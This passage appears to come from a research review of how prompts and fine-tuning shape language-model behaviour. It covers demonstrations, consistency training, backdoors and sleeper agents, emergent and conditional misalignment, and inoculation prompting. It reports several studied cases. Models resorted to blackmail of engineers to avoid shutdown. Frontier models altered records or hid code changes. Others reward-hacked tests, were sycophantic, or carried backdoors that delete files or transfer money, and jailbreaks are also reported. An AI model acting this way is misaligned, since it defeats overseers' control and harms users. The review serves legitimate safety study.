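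Murray and colleagues then placed example conversations before questions of this type. Some examples accepted true claims, some showed the rejecting habit, and others came from unrelated datasets. All three kinds reduced the rate of mistaken rejections to well below its level with no examples. Examples of rejection produced more rejections than other kinds of text, but the rate was still lower after ten of them than after a single example of accepting a true claim.

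According to Murray and colleagues, this probably happened because the model had learned the habit from short conversations with nothing before the question. Any earlier text makes the context less like the training data. The same may have happened with the backdoors that Mo and colleagues tested.

A researcher who had tried only the examples that accept true claims would have seen the habit weaken quickly, and might have concluded that it was a weak disposition that a little evidence could reverse, although unrelated conversations also weakened it. The belief dynamics model can't represent this result as it stands, because when γ is positive, demonstrations of rejection can only make rejection more likely.

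Researchers can control for this by running a second series in which unrelated conversations of the same length replace the demonstrations. At each number of demonstrations, the log odds with the demonstrations minus the log odds with the unrelated conversations estimates how much the demonstrations' content contributes. A third series, with demonstrations of the original habit, would test whether the content works in the expected direction.

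Irrelevant text can also matter when it replaces the model's own reasoning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice until more than three quarters of the data were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share increased. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though Kaplan is less certain of this estimate. An N* measured with reasoning switched on may therefore not apply when it is off.

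Kaplan also recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance, and stating how large a change could have gone undetected when the result is null. For N*, this would mean repeating the measurement with different demonstrations. If the behaviour hasn't crossed over by the longest prompt, say 128 demonstrations, the result shows only that N* is above 128, not that the disposition is irreversible.

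A reasonable test of whether training has strengthened a disposition would compare several models before and after the same training. It would report the log odds at each number of demonstrations, alongside the curve for irrelevant text, and use N* only as a summary. This is practical for yes/no questions, where even very small probabilities can be calculated from the model's scores. Open-ended answers would require many more samples, because a behaviour with log odds of −9 would appear about once in 8,000.

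### Other measures of persistence

Some researchers vary the kind of challenge instead of its amount. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth. They used several methods to give Llama 3.3 70B Instruct false beliefs, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. These included a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 candidates, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with ordinary web text.

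Both methods worked well on related tasks that didn't question the belief. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the belief by telling the model to rely on common sense and first principles, asking it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns. When challenged, the model often abandoned beliefs from the system prompt but mostly kept those from the documents, except for the most implausible ones. In the Bayesian account, the system prompt had supplied evidence for the false claim but left the prior favouring the truth, so less opposing evidence was needed to reverse the belief.

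These challenges resemble ordinary use more than a long list of demonstrations does, but they have no common unit of measurement and can give conflicting results. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Also, the study is about factual beliefs, which may not behave like habits such as refusing or flattering.

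In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with DPO to favour either logic ("Thinking") or empathy ("Feeling") in their decisions, then gave each trained model a single prompt instructing it to do the opposite. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the trained model's choices still differed from the original model's in the direction of the training. In the other 26.1%, the prompt reversed the direction of the difference.

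Liu and colleagues warn that an effect can keep its direction but become much weaker. In one of their tasks, the model chooses between two machines with uncertain payouts. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the machine it had less information about.

| Model | No prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained towards Feeling | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| Difference in log odds | −1.8 | −0.6 |

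The method counts the training as having persisted here, because 66.3% is still below the original 74.3%. But when both models receive the same prompt, only about a third of the training's effect remains. As with Lyu and colleagues' templates, a change in the prior alone can't explain this. The method can also make the opposite mistake, counting a reversal when a strong prompt pushes the trained model past the original model's unprompted rate, even if the two models would still differ under that prompt.

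For conversations, the closest equivalent of N* is the Turn of Flip from SYCON Bench, a sycophancy test. The user disagrees with the model for five rounds, and the Turn of Flip is the round in which the model first abandons its position. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the user never offers a valid reason to change position, so the test can't distinguish a model that resists empty pressure from one that ignores good arguments. The Turn of Flip also misses a model that gradually softens its position without changing sides.

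*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) instead calculates the share of answers that have stayed the same in every round so far, which gives a full curve. This share can fall to half even if the model is never more likely than not to change its answer. If each reply independently had a 13% chance of abandoning the original position, only about half of the conversations would go five rounds without a change, but 87% of the replies in any given round would still defend the original position. A crossover point based on the first change can therefore come much earlier than one based on how the model usually answers.

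## Training against behaviour that a context elicits

When a developer finds that some kind of context elicits bad behaviour, the obvious remedy is to train the model against that behaviour. The behaviour may then disappear from ordinary tests even if the original context still elicits it. In Bayesian terms, training may have lowered only the prior probability of the behaviour, or it may also have weakened the evidence that the context provides for it.

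### Small models tuned towards one source

Arora and colleagues looked for these changes in their small models, which had up to 114 million weights and were trained on five artificial sources, each representing a behaviour. They tuned the models towards one source, gave them demonstrations, and fitted their scaling law to the results. Besides the prior, the law gives the probability of a demonstration under its own source, which indicates how well the model has learned that source.

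In one experiment, the models were fine-tuned on documents from the favoured source alone, with between 1% and 100% of the data in five passes through the pre-training set. Small amounts mainly moved the prior, which jumped to the favoured source once the data passed a threshold. Larger amounts also damaged the models' knowledge of the other four sources. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before demonstrations of a disfavoured source stopped working. The effect of model size on the damage to knowledge is less clear. According to the paper's text, the damage begins at about the same amount of data in every model, but a figure caption describes it as slower in larger ones.

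Adding demonstrations has different effects on a model with a lower prior than on one with damaged knowledge. In the earlier example, the unwanted behaviour has a prior of 0.001, and each demonstration has a probability of 60% under that behaviour and 20% under the alternative.

| Effect of training | Demonstrations until the behaviour is more likely than not | Limit for the probability of the next demonstration |
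|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 60% |
| Prior falls to 0.000001 | 13 | 60% |
| 60% falls to 30% | 18 | 30% |
| 60% falls to 20% | No number is enough | 20% |

The behaviour comes back in full, but later, if training has changed the model's prior, and weakly or not at all if training has damaged the model's knowledge.

The researchers also tried DPO, with a document from the favoured source as the preferred text and one from another source as the rejected text. Although they used only a tenth as much data, DPO changed more than the prior. It lowered the probability of text from every source, including the favoured one, which is a known side effect of DPO.

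The fitted numbers are also less reliable after heavy tuning. The Bayesian law's average error was 0.0279 after pre-training, 0.0704 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.0852 after DPO, and the three rival laws had similar errors. Part of the increase may come from the measure, which divides the error by the average probability, because tuning lowers many of those probabilities. Still, the finding that light tuning mostly moves the prior is better supported than any exact account of what heavy tuning does.

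### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues then compared the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. The fitted prior for unwanted behaviour was lower in the tuned model for harmful requests and for three personality questionnaires. But with enough demonstrations, the posterior probability of the behaviour still rose to its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior but not the model's knowledge, perhaps because it uses much less computation than pre-training. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning raised the number of demonstrations needed to override safety training but did not change how their effect scaled with their number.

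The saturation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the posterior is inferred from the fitted law and not observed directly. The fitting procedure requires each demonstration to be more probable under the demonstrated behaviour than under the alternative, so the posterior must approach 100% with enough demonstrations. The informative finding is that it did so within the length of a real prompt.

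A change in the prior alone also doesn't fully explain the raw probabilities. The tuned model generally learned better from demonstrations than the pre-trained one, whose performance deteriorated, but harmful requests were an exception. Instruction tuning may therefore have weakened the effect of harmful demonstrations as well as lowering the prior. On other tasks it may have made demonstrations more effective, which would fit Wolf and colleagues' estimate that hostile sentences carried more evidence in a chat model than in the model before post-training. But the two Llamas differ in far more than safety training, so the comparison can't show which part of post-training had which effect.

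### Triggers that survive safety training

If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the safety data, the model may already answer every training prompt well, so lowering the loss doesn't require removing the backdoor. The same applies to backdoors planted during pre-training, which *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports can survive benign post-training.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the classic result on this problem. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), it showed that some triggered behaviours can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers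 better instead of removing the behaviour. That makes sense if the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't contain it, because a model can then do well on all of them by becoming stricter about what counts as the trigger.

Huang and colleagues tested an indirect way to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. The defender fine-tunes a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that could handle files, email and bank payments, and gave it backdoors that led it, for example, to delete a file or transfer money.

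Installing the second backdoor erased the original one in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original trigger still worked at least partly, or set off the second backdoor's action instead. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost everything that was left. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results for this step.

Backdoors were harder to remove from models that had several. Installing another backdoor erased only about 36% of the existing ones, but training the new one away still brought 19 of 21 measured cases below 5%.

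Huang and colleagues could also distinguish recognising a trigger from acting on it, because each backdoor made the model state that it had noticed the trigger. They trained three models to acknowledge the known trigger, decline the harmful action and carry on with the user's task. The models then almost never took the harmful action, but they still recognised the trigger every time. A developer who measured only harmful actions would wrongly conclude that the training had removed the backdoor entirely.

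These results may overstate how easily training removes backdoors in practice. All the backdoors were made using the same basic method, including the statement of recognition, and this similarity may have helped training on one erase another. An attacker could also design a backdoor to withstand further fine-tuning.

Editing the weights directly is another option. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested this on backdoored versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, each with about four billion weights. One of its two kinds of trigger came from *Sleeper Agents*. After the edit, the models' internal activations no longer distinguished triggered responses from untriggered ones, while responses to harmful prompts kept the component associated with refusing. The edit therefore seems to have stopped the models from treating the trigger as special, as well as stopping the behaviour it elicited.

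### Training inside the eliciting context

A developer who knows which context elicits a behaviour can put that context in the training data. Consistency training does this by teaching a model to respond to a prompt that contains a misleading addition as it would if the addition were absent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both start from a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which contains the same request plus an addition such as the user's mistaken opinion or a fictional framing.

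Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The model first answers the clean prompt, and this answer y becomes the target for the wrapped prompt. The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

−Σ ln P(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Activation consistency training (ACT) works inside the network and needs no answer. It minimises the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that follow the addition, which the two prompts share. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the model before training.

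For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where the model refused the plain request but answered it when it was wrapped in a jailbreak. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the attack success rate on the ClearHarm set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%, a drop of 4.3 in log odds. The tests mixed jailbreaks from training with new ones, so memorised wording doesn't fully explain the result, but the result doesn't show how well the training works on new jailbreaks alone.

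The table gives Gemini's results averaged over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones that look harmful.

| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT was far more effective but made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce these refusals. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

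#### Personas, learned triggers and repeated rejection

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to personas that a context induces. They placed up to 32 biographical facts about a famous person or fictional character before a question. No single fact was harmful, but together the facts led a 27-billion-parameter model to answer as that person or character. They then trained the model on 200 examples with facts about Hitler, plus 200 ordinary instructions, and tested it on 44 personas. Besides BCT and ACT, they tried matching the model's attention patterns and the activations in its feed-forward layers.

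| Training | Harmful personas adopted | Alignment score, harmful personas | Alignment score, benign personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 96 |
| Attention patterns | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| Feed-forward activations | 0% | 100 | 60 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and the figures are for 32 facts. BCT removed the context's effect completely, even for the 43 personas absent from training. Training on facts about Gandhi gave identical results. The model had evidently learned not to take on any identity from such facts, not just Hitler's.

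However, the test used only four questions, all of which were also in the pool of training questions, and each persona's adoption rate is based on just six answers. The study didn't test whether the model could still play a character when a user openly asked it to.

BCT can also suppress behaviour that earlier training tied to a prompt. Inoculation prompting trains a model on bad behaviour under a prompt that asks for it, and the same prompt can later bring the behaviour back. Three models trained this way on reckless advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. Gautam and colleagues had each model answer without the prompt, then trained it to give those answers with the prompt present. About 200 examples cut the rate of misaligned answers by 96% to 100%. A control that trained on 200 ordinary instructions reduced the rate only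 partly, so the content of the extra training mattered. The reduction extended to paraphrases of the prompt, but in two other datasets the most openly malicious general prompt still had some effect.

The choice of what to match mattered most in long conversations. After 20 rounds in which the user rejected every answer, Gemma 3 27B wrote visibly distressed replies in 62.4% of general conversations and 89.3% of those about maths puzzles. BCT reduced both rates to zero. With ACT and the two other internal methods, the rates were between 84.8% and 94.7%. Gautam and colleagues point out that these methods have nothing suitable to match for most of a long conversation, because most of it has no counterpart in the clean prompt. BCT instead specifies the calm reply directly.

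It is unclear whether this training also changed how the model treats harmful requests. The main text reports that the attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%, but an appendix gives the same numbers as refusal rates, in which case the rise would be an improvement.

Gautam and colleagues found that BCT had almost no benefit on ordinary jailbreak tests. Across five open models, the average ClearHarm rate was 35% before training and 36% after. They had far less training data than Irpan and colleagues, between 65 and 175 suitable requests per model, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

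### What consistency training teaches

Users who suggest an answer are sometimes right, so training a model to resist misleading suggestions should leave it able to accept correct ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions and cues such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, attention matching and a reinforcement learning method.

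All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced how often the models followed correct ones by about as much. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong when given no suggestion, adding a correct suggestion in one version and a wrong one in another. Before training, the models followed either kind more than half the time. The drop for correct suggestions differed from the drop for wrong ones by between −2 and +7 percentage points.

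This follows from the training objective, which targets the model's behaviour without the cue, so the model can minimise the loss by ignoring the cue altogether. In addition, about 80% of the suggestions in the training data were wrong. The researchers tried to fix BCT by using the correct answers to choose its targets, but this mostly weakened the training, and the model still didn't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. They cite other work that used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers when the cues were right half the time. The models in that work continued to benefit from correct cues.

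The position of the cue mattered too. Every suggestion in training came before the question. In a comparison limited to cues of similar initial strength, ACT removed 82% of Llama's cue following when the suggestion came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. Using cues in four positions during BCT made it work for cues at the end of the prompt too, though in Llama this halved the benefit when the cue came first. Gautam and colleagues saw a sharper contrast in the model they trained to stay calm. Its alignment score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when biographical facts came before the question, and fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after it.

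As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their own answers with no cues. In Gemma, this produced about two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue, while in Llama it made cue following worse. Without this control, a developer working with Gemma would attribute too much of the improvement to including the cue in training.

After training, cues still influenced answers through the same attention heads, components that move information between tokens, though less strongly. A few of these heads carry much of a cue's influence. When a cue still misled a trained model, the researchers reset those few heads to their values from the uncued prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads.

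Brief fine-tuning on harmless instructions made every consistency-trained model follow cues more often again, but it also had this effect on models without consistency training. After subtracting this general increase, Gupta and colleagues found no clear evidence of further relapse in the consistency-trained models.

#### When the model's own answers are bad

Consistency training can copy only behaviour that the model already has. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed examples where the clean answer was bad. To study models that already misbehave, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned 108 models to show a particular fault and then applied one of seven methods. Two were BCT and ACT, and the others were consistency methods in a broader sense. One, for instance, samples several answers and trains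 the model on the one it is most confident in.

The outcome depended on the fault. Some methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, and some reduced the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow harmful training in about 75%. Sycophancy usually got worse, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training suppresses faults that appear erratically and strengthens stable ones.

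They also studied methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They proved that this selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. The increase is larger when there are more candidates. In their experiments, however, much of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the model's own answers, even without selection.

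### What separates success from failure

Training has most reliably removed a context's effect when the training data paired that context, or a similar one, with good answers. Safety training that never includes a backdoor's trigger gives the model no such examples. BCT provides them, but its benefits shrank when Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to another part of the prompt.

What counts as close is an empirical question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured closeness for the opposite kind of training, in which narrow harmful data make a model misbehave more widely. It compared the original model's activations on each test prompt with the average for the training prompts. The farther a test prompt was from that average, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with a strong correlation in all twelve settings. If training against a behaviour spreads in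 the same way, developers could estimate in advance which contexts it will miss, but the study tested only harmful training.

Training data can help even when it doesn't closely resemble the context that elicits the unwanted behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on fictional dilemmas in which models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's companion post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that earlier models resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same evaluation. Anthropic eventually chose training examples in which the user, rather than the model, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight.

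Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in this work, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15% (−0.5 in log odds), or to 3% (−2.2) when the responses also contained ethical reasoning. It also reports that three million tokens of advice to users with dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios. This may be because a user's dilemma is closer to the model's own than the wording suggests, or because the model can apply the reasoning in situations that the data don't cover.

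This training has not covered every context. Later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog note the progress on blackmail, but found that frontier models still misbehaved in new simulated workplaces, for example by altering records or hiding a change to code.

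## Training that leaves a behaviour tied to its context

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies for misalignment caused by harmful training data: mixing in harmless examples, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. After each remedy, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers to the standard test questions, and often none. But the misaligned answers returned when the prompt contained cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment,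 and it works like an unintended backdoor.

The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and used GPT-4o to judge them.

### Diluting harmful data

Dubiński and colleagues used harmful and harmless training examples that were nearly alike. They generated thousands of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe to eat. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the questions were changed to involve the sea. It did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The misbehaviour had spread well beyond recipes, but it still depended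 on the subject of the harmful recipes.

In a second experiment, the training data combined insecure code with ordinary chat answers. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the standard questions.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
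|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With 20% insecure code in the training data, the coding prompt raised the log odds of a misaligned answer by at least 4.3 in GPT-4o and 3.0 in GPT-4.1. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the effect. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt, and some remained even at 5%. A developer who tested only without that prompt would have seen two models that looked almost equally safe.

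Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its loss on harmful examples either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in contexts that resemble those examples. Training on ordinary chat answers as well discourages only the first change. A generally worse model predicts those answers badly, but a model that is worse only in contexts like the harmful examples can still predict them well, because none of them comes with the coding prompt. A backdoor can survive safety training for the same reason, as in *Sleeper Agents*, when the training data doesn't include the backdoor's trigger.

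### Repairing the model afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. After 10,000 examples, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. They tested three models with 800 answers each, so these rates correspond to about ten misaligned answers with the prompt and one without it. The remaining misbehaviour is probably real, but its rate is very uncertain.

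This repair worked far better than mixing, even though the harmless examples didn't contain the coding prompt either. Training on harmless examples can therefore change behaviour in a context that those examples don't cover. Perhaps the effect was stronger here because the model was no longer being trained on insecure code, which had the opposite effect.

Dubiński and colleagues cite a study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to reward hack then received safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the models no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where they acted as agents.

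### How inoculation prompting works

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in separate papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, start with training data that teach both something useful and something unwanted. They add a short system prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour, but leave the answers unchanged. They fine-tune the model as usual, then test it without the added prompt.

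For example, ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems with answers in Spanish and capital letters taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training problem came with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Similarly, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on three datasets almost eliminated emergent misalignment. One of these datasets contained only eccentric tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code.

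Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, tested whether a model could learn useful skills from bad data. They trained Qwen2-7B only on programming solutions that cheated by returning the value the visible test expected. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. They think it learned to follow instructions and write proper code without adopting the cheating. In their experiments, inoculation also did better than a method called Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, which adds a safety instruction only after training.

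The method can be sensitive to wording. In a test on sycophancy, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct protected the model much better than an otherwise identical instruction to "respond" that way. Developers also have to know which behaviour they want to prevent. The protection may weaken with longer training.

#### The claimed mechanism

Both groups think that inoculation works because the prompt already produces the behaviour, which leaves less for training to teach. Wichers and colleagues put this into a formula:

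change = k × (T_data − T_prompt)

T_data is how often the training answers show the behaviour, and T_prompt is how often the original model shows it under the training prompt. The assumption is that training closes the gap between the two. The factor k is the share of this change that carries over to an ordinary prompt, so the left side of the equation is the change a user would see.

Suppose that 90% of the training answers cheat, and that the original model cheats 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 80% under the inoculation prompt. If k is 1, training under the ordinary prompt raises cheating under that prompt by 85 points, to 90%. Training under the inoculation prompt raises cheating under the ordinary prompt by only 10 points, to 15%.

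*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea in log probabilities. It defines the effect of the inoculation prompt on an answer as

A = ln P(answer | inoculation prompt) − ln P(answer | ordinary prompt)

The larger A is, the less training can increase reward by making that answer more probable. In the Bayesian account, the prompt supplies the evidence for the bad behaviour, so training doesn't have to raise the behaviour's prior probability.

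The formula predicts that prompts which elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning will protect better. Wichers and colleagues found this in four of the five cases they tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen2-7B, which had no instruction training. None of the inoculation prompts made it cheat before fine-tuning, yet they still protected it. Either the model learned to follow the prompts early in fine-tuning, or something other than the claimed mechanism helped.

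### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues noticed that some system prompts still brought out misalignment in their inoculated models, including one that only mentioned writing insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even more innocuous prompts could do the same. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The copies gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and copies trained on secure code did not.

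A wider range of triggers brought out a trained persona. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all included the same unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when that instruction was present.

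Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of them when the system prompt was removed, even though the formatting instruction remained. But restoring the inoculation prompt raised the persona's rate to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although it gives the opposite instruction.

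The results varied greatly between runs of the same training. Under the prompt about being funny, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A developer who tests one run therefore learns little about which triggers will remain in another. A different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it.

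The inoculation prompt itself predictably revives the behaviour. It is an instruction to show the behaviour, and the formula is based on the assumption that the model learns to show it fully under that prompt. Even before this training, a model may behave badly when told that it is malicious and evil, so some of the effect may not come from training. Harmless and opposite prompts are more informative because they shouldn't elicit the behaviour at all.

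Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, confirmed that such triggers are common. After inoculation, the unwanted behaviour returned in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or just mentioned the subject of the training data.

Stating a good reason for the behaviour in the training prompts can have a similar result. In one dataset, users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, and earlier research found no emergent misalignment in models trained on it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this dataset and then presented the standard questions as preparation for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never when they asked the questions normally. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

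### Training on the model's own answers

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before answering. The inoculation experiments above instead fine-tuned models on answers from other sources, without any reasoning.

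Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested whether these two differences mattered. They used a dataset of confident but obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for such answers. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote a set of answers, and the researchers fine-tuned each model once on its own set and once on the other model's. They discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a", because a model trained on exactly what it would have written would have almost nothing to learn.

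In a related experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on Qwen's answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen's | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen's, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
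| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen's, written after reasoning that the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen's, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers lowered the log odds by 0.7 and left no misalignment under harmless or opposite prompts. This fits the claimed mechanism, because a model that already gives such answers when asked has less to learn from them. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, using a longer inoculation prompt. Training on the model's own answers substantially reduced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. Across a range of training data for both models, conditional misalignment rose as the probability the models assigned to the training answers fell.

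Reasoning also seems to help, though the comparison is hard to interpret. The log odds for DeepSeek fell by 1.2 when it trained on answers whose reasoning had been removed, and by another 0.7 when the reasoning was included. Most of the improvement came without any reasoning text to learn from. This part may have come from differences in answers written after reasoning, or from the empty tags left where the reasoning had been.

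These experiments imitate only two features of reinforcement learning. They make Anthropic's large reduction more plausible, but they don't show that its models have no hidden triggers. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the reduction without the inoculation prompt, so their models could still be conditionally misaligned.

### Explained away or tied to the prompt

Inoculation might work because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, so training on them changes the model little. Or the model might learn the behaviour in full, but only for contexts that resemble the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this second effect conditionalization. In Wichers and colleagues' formula, the first effect makes the difference in brackets small, while conditionalization makes k small.

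Both effects can produce the same test result, as the earlier example shows.

| Prompt in training | Cheating under that prompt before training | k | Cheating under an ordinary prompt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 1 | 90% |
| Inoculation | 80% | 1 | 15% |
| Irrelevant | 5% | 0.12 | 15% |

An irrelevant sentence can't explain the cheating, so any protection it gives has to come from a low k. Riché and Warncke tried such sentences, including "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", in seven experiments modelled on the two original papers. In most of the experiments, at least one irrelevant prompt partly suppressed what the model had learned, and a few of these prompts worked as well as real inoculation prompts. Emergent misalignment fell even when the model was trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with a generic one about a helpful assistant.

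They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, thousands in most experiments. This keeps the explanation but removes the fixed wording that could serve as a cue. If the explanation alone provided the protection, the protection should have survived. It disappeared after training on insecure code and mostly disappeared after training on reward hacking. In another experiment, however, the paraphrases restored a wanted habit that the fixed prompt had suppressed, and the unwanted habit stayed rare. Paraphrases may also elicit the behaviour less reliably or make the prompt harder to learn from, so this test doesn't completely separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the fixed wording.

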